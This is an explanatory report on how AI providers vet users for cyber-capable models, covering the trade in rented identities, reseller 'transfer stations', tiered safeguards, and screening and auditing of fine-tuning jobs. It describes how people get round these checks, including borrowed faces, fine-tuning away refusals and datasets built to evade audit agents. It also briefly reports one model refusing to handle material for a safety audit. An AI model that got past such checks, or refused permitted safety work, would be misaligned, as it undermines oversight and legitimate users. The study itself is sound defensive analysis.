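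A 24-year-old whom Cheng calls Victoria answered an offer on X in early November. The brokers put her in a group chat, gave her an email address and a payment card, and had her open an account and buy a subscription. She earned 16,000 rupiah (about $1), which she estimated was 3% of her monthly income. Azwa, a university student, found similar work and then began recruiting others. Each completed job paid 50,000 rupiah (about $3), with 20,000 going to her and 30,000 to the recruit. She thinks she recruited about 20 people. Some of them had to pass a face check, and the job ended if they failed. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts.

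Other people in the chain earn more. A seller who calls himself OnChain Chris told Cheng that his team was travelling through Indonesia to find people who would open and verify accounts for customers in China. His social media profile linked to a shop that charged $20 for identity verification, on top of $80 a month for Claude Pro or $180 for Max. Azwa's recruits may not have worked for that shop, so the gap between their $1.63 and its $20 is only a rough guide to the brokers' margin.

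Some brokers had done this before. One of them, Maoli, arranged identity checks for customers of cryptocurrency exchanges and used largely the same people abroad for Claude. Individual customers bring him one or two accounts, while operators of account pools bring batches. The trade in borrowed identities therefore predates Claude's checks and would probably survive if Anthropic dropped them.

Not every advertisement leads to a working account. The Hong Kong news report *Claude實名驗證催生灰色產業 帳號商疑赴印尼農村找大媽刷臉註冊*, from HK01, cautions that photographs of village sign-ups don't prove that sales went through. It also describes a seller who guaranteed the first login but offered nothing if Anthropic later banned the account. Cheng found no reliable figures for how long rented accounts last. One buyer, the founder of an image-generation company, said he had lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. Another paid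 1,250 yuan, about $190, and never got into Claude.

Many buyers never handle an account. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, described the "transfer stations" through which Chinese developers use Claude, often at about a tenth of the official price. A station is a reseller's server outside China. It receives a developer's request, forwards it to Anthropic as if it came from the station, and passes the answer back. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that few participants run the whole business:

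- Account merchants supply the stations with accounts, and others supply phone numbers and payment cards. Some agents recruit real people to pass identity checks.
- Station operators take payment through Chinese apps and spread requests across their pool of accounts, replacing those that Anthropic closes.
- The customers include developers, companies and smaller resellers, who repackage the access for buyers of their own.

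The low prices come partly from sharing flat-rate subscriptions among several users. Some stations also substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer chose. Chinese developers told Qian that some stations make their real profit by selling customers' conversations, but she could not verify how widespread this is.

Suppose one of Azwa's recruits passes the check with a genuine document and a face that matches the photo. The provider has correctly established that she exists and was there that day, but a check at sign-up can't establish who will use the account. If the account goes into a station's pool, dozens of strangers use it under her name, and the provider sees their requests coming from the station. Banning the account punishes her, if anyone, while the station moves its customers to another account. Spotting accounts that several people share requires monitoring.

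Most of these customers want a good programming assistant, and their presence is little evidence of how many criminals rent identities. But Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly avoid identification in the same way as a developer getting round a regional block. The argument holds for ordinary subscriptions, which the shops in Cheng's investigation advertised. An applicant for Red Team Access would also need a credible company, which costs far more than a dollar to rent. The vetting for individual Defense Access is weaker, since a borrowed face and a plausible description would meet most of the form's requirements.

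### An invented example of what vetting can do

Nobody has published the error rates of these programmes, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that the vetting catches 90% of the malicious applicants and refuses 5% of the honest ones.

| | Refused | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
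| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

This is a good filter, since it reduces the malicious share from one in 100 applicants to about one in 940 admitted customers. Yet 495 of the 585 refusals, about 85%, went to honest people, because they far outnumbered malicious applicants. If only ten applicants in 10,000 were malicious, honest people would make up about 98% of refusals at the same error rates. A provider should therefore not treat a refusal as good evidence of bad intent, and should give refused applicants some way to make their case.

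If everyone refused could apply once more, and the second review were independent of the first, the number of honest people shut out would fall from 495 to about 25, but the number of malicious people admitted would rise from 10 to 19. Real second reviews aren't independent, because reviewers can see the earlier application and applicants can bring better evidence, so both numbers would probably change less than this. The calculation still makes OpenAI's refusal to allow retries easier to understand, and it shows how many honest applicants that refusal may shut out.

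If the ten malicious customers who pass vetting are all sellers with 30 buyers each, 300 people can use what they sell, three times the number of malicious people who applied. Vetting still helps a great deal, since 100 sellers would have served 3,000 buyers. But the harm now depends on the number of sellers multiplied by the number of buyers each one serves. Cutting each seller's buyers from 30 to 10 would reduce the total to 100. To get the same result through vetting alone, the provider would have to catch nearly 97% of malicious applicants instead of 90%, and would probably refuse more honest ones.

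Rented identities also weaken the 90% figure, which depends on malicious applicants looking different from honest ones. Someone who sends a real person with a clean record to take the check removes much of that difference.

### Who gets shut out

Independent specialists have the clearest complaint. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers penetration testing, however good their record, although OpenAI has admitted some as exceptions. Anthropic's alternative route for small firms requires either two certified testers, which a consultant who works alone can't provide, or one recent CVE credit in the firm's name, which a consultant may not have if clients keep their flaws confidential.

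Individuals are eligible for the defensive tier at both companies, and OpenAI has said it expects access to broaden as verification improves. There is also a reasonable case for starting with firms, which have a registration, staff and a reputation to lose. But a firm is not necessarily more honest than a person, and anyone can register one and wait a year.

Physical keys also exclude some people. Forrester notes that they may be unavailable in certain countries, that organisations have to pay to ship and replace them, and that people with limited dexterity or vision may find them hard to use. It suggests that software passkeys tied to one device could be more convenient. OpenAI has arranged special prices with the key maker Yubico and accepts compatible keys from other makers, which helps with cost but not with availability.

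Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who lost their accounts as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport. One was a paying customer living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team told him it had found many signs of policy violations but did not name any.

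Anthropic had not commented on these complaints when Meduza published them. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans, and some holders of Chinese passports passed the same check. Anthropic's published rules don't mention citizenship. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), they exclude people who are physically in an unsupported country, companies registered there and those companies' employees anywhere, and companies controlled by people or organisations from those countries.

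The Russian press presented this as a new rule in November, but the list of supported countries was the same in May. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of that autumn's changes as clarifications. Enforcement does seem to have tightened. An engineer at the Russian company MWS AI estimated that Anthropic had blocked about nine in ten active Russian accounts or sent them for further checks, and that fewer than 5% of people who submitted documents passed. ua.news' *Nearly 90% of Russian users have lost access to Claude* notes that Anthropic has not confirmed these figures, which are based on market contacts, social media posts and a survey.

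One possible explanation is that Anthropic treats a Russian passport, without a residence permit from elsewhere, as a sign that the user is really in Russia. This would catch some people who were breaking the rules, since many Russians did reach Claude through a VPN, which hides the user's location. It would also mistake proof of citizenship for evidence of location. Anthropic directs people who think it banned them wrongly to an appeal form, but at least one of the Russian users had already appealed without success.

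Identity checks also require honest customers to provide sensitive data. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that the selfie or video lets Anthropic obtain a template of the user's facial geometry. It also reports that a spokesperson said the privacy policy change affected only a small group of users. Anthropic says that Persona, the outside company that runs the checks, keeps the images, and that Anthropic views them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and doesn't train models on them. Persona may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention.

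These promises cover the data Persona holds, but they can't protect Azwa's recruits from the brokers who organised the work. Qian warns that resellers of faces and documents could later use them to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes, and the person in the photograph could be held responsible.

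## Access tiers: what verified users can do that others cannot

Customers who pass vetting get an access tier that determines which models they can use and how much the safeguards block. Providers can change the two independently. Anyone can use Claude Opus 5.5, but only verified defenders can use it for some security work. Ordinary customers can't use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber, even for harmless requests.

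In OpenAI's published example of the default access level, a customer asks GPT-5.5 for an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, in this case one that is already public. The system may flag the chat as a possible security risk and suggest applying for trusted access. Or the model may decline and offer something defensive, such as a program that checks whether a computer runs the vulnerable version. A professional tester might need the exploit itself to show a client that the flaw is serious.

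Withholding a model is cruder than tiering access, because only people on the company's list can use it. Everyone else is shut out, including people who only want help with ordinary programming. With tiers, the company can sell one model to everybody and loosen the blocks for some. This only works if the blocks are good. Otherwise, the company can only stop strangers from misusing the model by withholding it from them. The two approaches can also overlap. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, so when Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a few partners, it was withholding a less restricted version of Fable 5.

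### From guest lists to tiers

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme on 5 February 2026, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It expected many models with strong hacking abilities, some of them open-weight, to become widely available soon, and it wanted defenders to benefit first. Teams that needed an even more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

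In April, Anthropic at first gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to about 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a general release would need safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse, and that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them.

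On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services. It estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. It expected other companies to have equally capable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, so the access gave partners a head start.

Partners reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated high or critical severity. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the figures come from 33 reports covering only some partners, and fewer than half of those partners said how many flaws they had fixed. Anthropic thinks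 the true impact is at least five times greater, but the flaws remain a risk until someone fixes them.

The head start may have been short. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, though that doesn't show it was as good at hacking.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Until then, the program had offered vetted security teams a single level of access to the Opus and Sonnet models. OpenAI's program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers.

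### Anthropic's three tiers

| Tier | Who can apply | Security work it covers | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that suspected flaws are real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Adds authorised penetration testing, and building exploits and other attack tools | Up to 75 |
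| Specialized Access | Organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Adds authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems, and research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

All three tiers offer the same models, including Mythos 5.2, so moving up a tier changes only what is blocked. Customers outside the programme can't use the recent Mythos models directly, but according to Help Net Security they can still use the generally available models to review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in source code they own. Anthropic advises organisations to give Specialized Access only to the small group whose work Red Team Access still blocks, Defense Access to the rest of the security staff and developers who do similar work, and no tier to everyone else.

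The seat limits are strict. Every administrator counts as a user, and if the total goes over the limit, every workspace (an area that an organisation sets up for a group of its users) loses access until the total is back within the limit. An organisation can add only people from the team it named in its application. Defense Access is much looser. On a Team plan, which Anthropic sells to smaller organisations, it applies to every user, including people who do no security work, such as a bookkeeper.

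### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI changes both settings. The table shows how each tier treats a request when the customer has switched Daybreak on.

| Model | No special access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except for users in organisations approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
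| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue access has proved her identity and bought a physical key, but she gets the same help from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, as any other customer. She gets extra help only from older or smaller models. At Anthropic, the same researcher could use the strongest Mythos model, but with many of its blocks still in place. Both companies limit what a lightly vetted individual can do, OpenAI by restricting which models give extra help and Anthropic by restricting which blocks it removes.

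Specialised models may help verified users more by allowing more requests than by being more capable. In June, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only vetted users could access. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, while the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. A tester whose requests GPT-5.5 keeps refusing would probably notice the refusals more than this small gap.

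After OpenAI approves access, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and in the Codex programming app the user must also turn on a switch that is off by default. Access therefore depends on the request as well as the person, so a verified tester who leaves the switch off while fixing a spreadsheet gets the standard safeguards. This limits accidents but does little against a malicious user who has approval, since they can turn the switch on too.

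### Products that return only results

Some customers benefit from a restricted model without joining any tier. Since August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and a person has to approve each fix. They can't ask the model questions. Anthropic reasons in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards harm.

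This product is an access tier only in a loose sense, because customers receive a narrow output and can't use the model in the ordinary way. That greatly lowers the risk of misuse but doesn't remove it, since a list of flaws in stolen code would still be useful to a thief.

### What stays forbidden in every tier

Anthropic prohibits some activity however highly it trusts the customer:

- destroying data or devices on a large scale
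- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it
- physical damage
- extortion
- interfering in elections
- any request with stated malicious intent

OpenAI's rules depend more on permission. Approved users may not do unauthorised work, or share or sell their access. OpenAI also warns that Red doesn't remove every refusal.

Red Team Access prohibits some uses that Anthropic's filters may not be able to block. The filters still stop some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems, though the block on testing safety systems catches only people who say that is what they are doing. Extortion may give a filter little to detect, because the extortionist breaks in and copies data just as an authorised tester might, and can make the threat later in an email written without the model. Enforcing prohibitions like this one depends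 largely on monitoring, which is why Anthropic normally makes data retention a condition of the programme.

### What one wrongly admitted user could do

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation under realistic constraints. The model had five attempts at each of the 10 challenges, with safeguards set as they would be for customers at each access level.

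| Safeguards | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point in the attempt | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

With Red Team Access, the model succeeded in 34 of 50 attempts (68%). ETV Bharat reports a success rate of 67.6% with no safeguards, so Red Team Access made no visible difference to what the model could do on this benchmark. Fifty attempts are too few to be sure that the two rates are the same. If the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 54% to 79%. Repeated attempts at one challenge aren't independent, so the uncertainty is wider.

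The results made Anthropic confident that it could safely share these abilities with more defenders. They are good evidence for part of that claim, because the filters completely stopped an ordinary customer and let an approved tester work without interruption. But an impostor who gets Red Team Access can also work without interruption, except on the few actions that Anthropic blocks even in this tier. Ransomware is one of them, but quiet theft would look much like the permitted work.

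A person wrongly admitted to Defense Access is much less dangerous. All four attempts that the filters missed succeeded, so the filters, not the model's ability, were limiting this user. A patient attacker might keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 57% chance of at least one success. But the four successes could equally have come from one easy challenge, in which case more attempts at the other nine would achieve little. Either way, a long run of blocked attempts should make the account easier for the provider to notice.

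Red Team Access produced 8.5 times as many successes as Defense Access. If malicious users in both tiers each made the same number of attempts, Anthropic would have to admit 8.5 times fewer of them through Red Team vetting to keep the number of successful attacks equal. This partly justifies asking testing firms for much more evidence.

A single wrongly approved front company could have 75 users, and Anthropic relies partly on the company's own word that it has run background checks on them. The seat limit caps how many people can sign in, but not how many buyers they could supply.

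Comparing verified access with no access overstates what an impostor gains. Some attackers could use a stolen API key, a jailbreak or an open-weight model, so passing vetting doesn't take them from zero to 68%. The zero may also be too low for a skilled jailbreaker, since the published results cover the benchmark's own tasks and don't separately measure deliberate attempts to get past the filters.

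### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Comparisons between tiers assume that people use only the access they were granted. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without authorisation, when it was supposed to be available only to Glasswing partners. The group talked on a private Discord channel for people who gather information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web, the group's members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and one person involved appeared to work for an Anthropic contractor.

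*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model and still had access two weeks later. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its outside vendors' environments. A spokesperson said in CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* that the company had so far found no sign that the access went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. This early statement, made the day after Bloomberg's story, was about Anthropic's systems, so it couldn't rule out that members of the group had passed on what the model produced.

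David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and every new partner added to the risk. His argument supports small seat limits, although this leak seems to have come through one of Anthropic's suppliers, not a partner. Customer vetting would not have caught it because the contractor's employee wasn't a customer. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but a hobbyist group getting access with a contractor's help is weak evidence for that.

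On the same day as Bloomberg's story, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did not have access to Mythos Preview, although other parts of the US government did. This is the government's main cyber defence agency, and it helps to protect American banks and power plants. An enthusiasts' chat group had by then been using the model for two weeks.

### The government's part in choosing users

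Until the summer of 2026, the AI companies largely decided who got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how this gave them a new kind of power over the security industry, where firms had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure and now also compete on access to models.

The US government's formal role began on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. This part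 of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

Ten days later, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In effect, it created an access tier based on citizenship, which has little to do with a person's purpose or authority. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a transparent process set out in law.

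OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, reports that the company called this a short-term step towards wider release and did not want it to become the norm.

Accounts differ on whether the government could refuse a partner. In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* agrees with CNBC's sources and concludes that the government has gained control over distribution without legislation. That is plausible after the June suspension,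 since a company that has just lost two models for weeks may not feel free to turn down a voluntary request. But OpenAI's public statement confirms only that a list of names is shared with the government, not that it is submitted for approval.

The White House briefed invited companies on the framework on 4 August but decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies outside the meetings didn't know what it contained, and it was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could. Axios did learn some terms of the 30-day review. Models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and fewer of the developer's own employees would have access.

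In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the rules to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that it was big companies that had read them, while open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as among the most sought-after in corporate America. Applicants who don't know the criteria can't collect the right evidence or, if rejected, tell whether the reason was a security concern or a missing document.

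There is a reasonable case for secrecy. A front company could use published criteria to work out what to fake, and the government may have intelligence about such companies that it can't reveal. The case is stronger for the evidence about a particular applicant than for the general rules. Anthropic publishes detailed requirements for Red Team Access, even though hostile applicants can read them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the broader objection that the question of who may use these models is quietly moving out of open politics as governments come to treat frontier AI as a security matter.

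By October, the US government had an explicit role in one tier, Specialized Access. Anthropic and the government review every application together, and Anthropic sets no target for how long this takes. Existing Glasswing members moved into the tier without a new approval for models they already used. Anthropic's published rules give the government no similar role in Defense or Red Team applications, and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak describes only the company's own review. Reserving government review for Specialized Access makes sense if the government's limited attention should go to the 25-person teams that test power grids, where a mistake could be most serious.

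### Biology

All three tiers of Anthropic's programme change only the cybersecurity blocks, so a virologist in an organisation with Specialized Access faces the same biology safeguards as any other Claude customer. OpenAI's Daybreak is also a cybersecurity programme, and OpenAI's other safeguards still apply to its users. These companies or others may have separate arrangements for biologists.

A biology scheme could use the same two settings, but its vetting would need a different test of authority. A network's owner can consent to an attack on it, but nobody can consent for everyone a pathogen might infect. Vaccines also take far longer to develop than software patches, which are often ready within days. A provider would probably have to look for evidence such as a laboratory's licences and its safety committee's approval, which show that the institution is competent and supervised but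 not that the people at risk agreed.

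## Controls on fine-tuning

An access tier changes how a provider treats a customer's requests, and the provider can withdraw it without changing the model. But if a customer fine-tunes away some of a model's refusals, anyone can use the altered copy without encountering those refusals, even if they don't know how to jailbreak a model.

Customers of a hosted service usually can't download the models they fine-tune. Microsoft's cloud, for example, gives a customer exclusive use of the tuned model but not a copy of it. The customer can still connect the model to a website and let strangers question it, as many honest companies do. Xanthorox may have worked this way. In such cases, the provider hosts the seller's product until it closes the account.

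Customers who use hosted fine-tuning share responsibility for safety because they choose the training data. But only the provider can check the data, the altered model and how people use it. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, goes too far in arguing that the provider is fully responsible.

### Who may fine-tune, and which models

Most companies have not let customers fine-tune their strongest models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared eight developers as of November 2025. Anthropic allowed fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI allowed it for the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, when its flagship was GPT-5. Google was the exception and let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship at the time.

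Offering fine-tuning only on older models limits misuse even if every later check fails, because someone who removes an older model's refusals still has a less capable model. However, honest customers must choose between a model they can fine-tune and a more capable one.

Cloud platforms now offer more choice than the developers themselves:

| Platform | Models customers can fine-tune | Who can fine-tune them |
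|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models such as GPT-4.1 | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Customers whom Microsoft approves |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini | Existing fine-tuning customers, until at least April 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 models and some open models; reports on newer Gemini models conflict | Cloud customers, with an approved list for at least one newer model |
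| Amazon | Its own Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku and several open-weight models | Cloud customers |

Microsoft (2026) made its GPT-5 fine-tuning service generally available in May, but only to customers it has approved. This is the closest any of these platforms comes to an access tier for fine-tuning, though GPT-5 is more than a year older than OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. The service uses reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training favours the ones that score well. The more common method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers.

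Microsoft lets only existing customers continue training the older OpenAI models. In February, it advertised that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o, and invited customers to move their training data to Microsoft before the end of March.

Google's position is less clear. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a short news summary of Google's documentation, listed Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 models as tunable in June. The same month, a customer posted an *Allowlist request* on Google's forum because 3.1 Flash-Lite was missing from the models they could tune. They understood that Google was limiting access to a preview. Google may have documented the feature before opening it to everyone.

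Most of the models Amazon lets customers fine-tune carry less risk for their developers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers fine-tuning of its own Nova models and of Claude 3 Haiku. It has also added 12 open-weight models to a service that runs the training for the customer, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). They include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Refusing to fine-tune these open-weight models for a customer would achieve little, since anyone with enough computing power can download them and train them elsewhere.

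### How OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can submit jobs until 6 January 2027.

OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions on 14 January. A customer who fines-tunes the model on the last permitted day will have only about eight days to use the result, unless they can arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI offers in some cases. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement but is not adding new models to the fine-tuning service.

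OpenAI has given commercial and technical reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that fewer customers need fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions much better and writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster. The quoted passages don't mention safety. A customer on OpenAI's forum guessed that the company wanted to save money.

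Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, which sells tools for the kind of work that is replacing fine-tuning, so there is reason to discount some of Sawers's enthusiasm for the change. The email is better evidence of OpenAI's reasons, though OpenAI may not have listed all of them.

The closure removes one route for a specialist who wants to open an account and fine-tune an OpenAI model. But it screens poorly for bad intent, because eligibility depends on how recently a customer used the service. Anyone with an active account, including a criminal, can continue until January, and new customers can't start even if their purpose is legitimate.

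### Screening the training data

Microsoft automatically scans a customer's examples before training begins. If the scan finds harmful material above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft then names the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't charge the customer. This should catch careless users and people who upload openly harmful material.

Screening can also block people who have done nothing wrong. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the company had rejected clean training files as unsafe without explaining why. Another complained that OpenAI had blocked a dataset a month after they had spent time and money on it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these complaints without seeing the files. Neither company has published an error rate for its screening, so it is unclear how common such mistakes are.

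A malicious customer is harder to stop when their training data looks innocent. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, research from the UK's AI Security Institute by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, showed that checks that judge training examples or requests one at a time have fundamental limits in preventing misuse. A better filter for single examples would not solve this, so a provider also has to examine the whole training job and the resulting model.

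### Testing the altered model before release

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, when training finishes, the company tests the new model's behaviour in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own pass mark, and if too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. OpenAI shows customers which categories failed and refers them to its published rules for ideas about what to add to their training data. Microsoft also tests tuned models before customers can deploy them.

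Testing a fine-tuned model catches damage that is invisible in the training data, but the results can be inconsistent. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis reported that the same dataset and settings had once produced a model that passed but now produced one that failed. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again. The customer had apparently changed nothing, so the fault was probably in the test or the training service.

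Naming the failed categories is fair to honest customers, who need to know what to fix, but it also gives malicious customers some feedback. A provider could keep the explanations and have a human review accounts that fail repeatedly.

### An AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

A model that has learned harmful behaviour may still answer a standard set of test questions safely. To address this, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, had an AI agent investigate each fine-tuning job using the training data, the original model and the tuned model. They used Claude Sonnet 4 with no special training for the task. They also considered the stronger Opus 4, but its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material.

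The agent chooses how to investigate. It can read individual examples or get a summary of the whole dataset, ask both models the same question and compare their answers, and run a set of 330 harmful requests. If it notices a suspicious pattern in the data, it can adapt those requests to match and see whether the tuned model behaves differently. It can also write and run code. After about 20 steps, it gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains its reasons. The provider sets the score threshold for an alarm.

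The researchers tested it on 13 models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight were harmful, made with published methods that ordinary data screening had missed. The other five were tuned on benign datasets, including protein data and Kashmiri text. The researchers audited each model 20 times with each combination of tools, so each combination was used in 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones.

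| What the agent could use | Harmful jobs caught with no false alarms | Harmful jobs caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| The standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The data, questions and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten pooled audits, each with the data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% |

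The standard requests alone, a kind of test that providers rely on, caught fewer than one in five harmful fine-tuning jobs. The agent did much better when it could use the training data to decide what to ask.

The best detection rate, 56.2%, depends heavily on the alarm threshold. With every tool available, the agent raised a false alarm in one of the 100 benign audits. Avoiding it would have required counting only scores of 10 as alarms, which would have cut detection to 6.2% of the harmful jobs. One false alarm in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and the uncertainty is greater still because the 100 audits covered only five models.

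Pooling several agents' audits is more promising for a provider that has to avoid blocking honest customers. Ten agents audited the same job separately, and another read their reports, checked anything doubtful and gave the final score. This caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. But each job takes 11 agents to audit, and the researchers say even the single-agent version needs to cost less.

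Suppose 100 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the same proportion as in the invented vetting example. An agent with the best single-audit result would flag about 56 of the malicious jobs and miss the other 44, and it would also flag about 99 honest ones. A provider could reasonably send all 155 flagged jobs to human reviewers, but it would be a mistake to close the accounts automatically.

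The agent caught each of the eight kinds of harmful fine-tuning job at least some of the time. Its designers conclude that attackers could still evade it often, and they expect some to build datasets that confuse or mislead it. A newer model than Claude Sonnet 4, which is well over a year old, might make a better auditor, but attackers have newer models too. All 13 test models came from supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to the reinforcement fine-tuning that Microsoft sells for GPT-5.

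### Monitoring the altered model in use

The provider's filters still apply after a fine-tuned model is deployed. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls work after a model has been trained, also lists per-account usage limits and account suspension among the measures that a fine-tuner can't change, unless the fine-tuner controls the platform where the model runs.

For that situation, *Beyond Training* favours verification, meaning proof of which model is running. A provider that hosts a tuned model already knows this, so verification matters more when a company runs its own altered copy and its customers or a regulator want to know whether that copy is the version that passed the tests.

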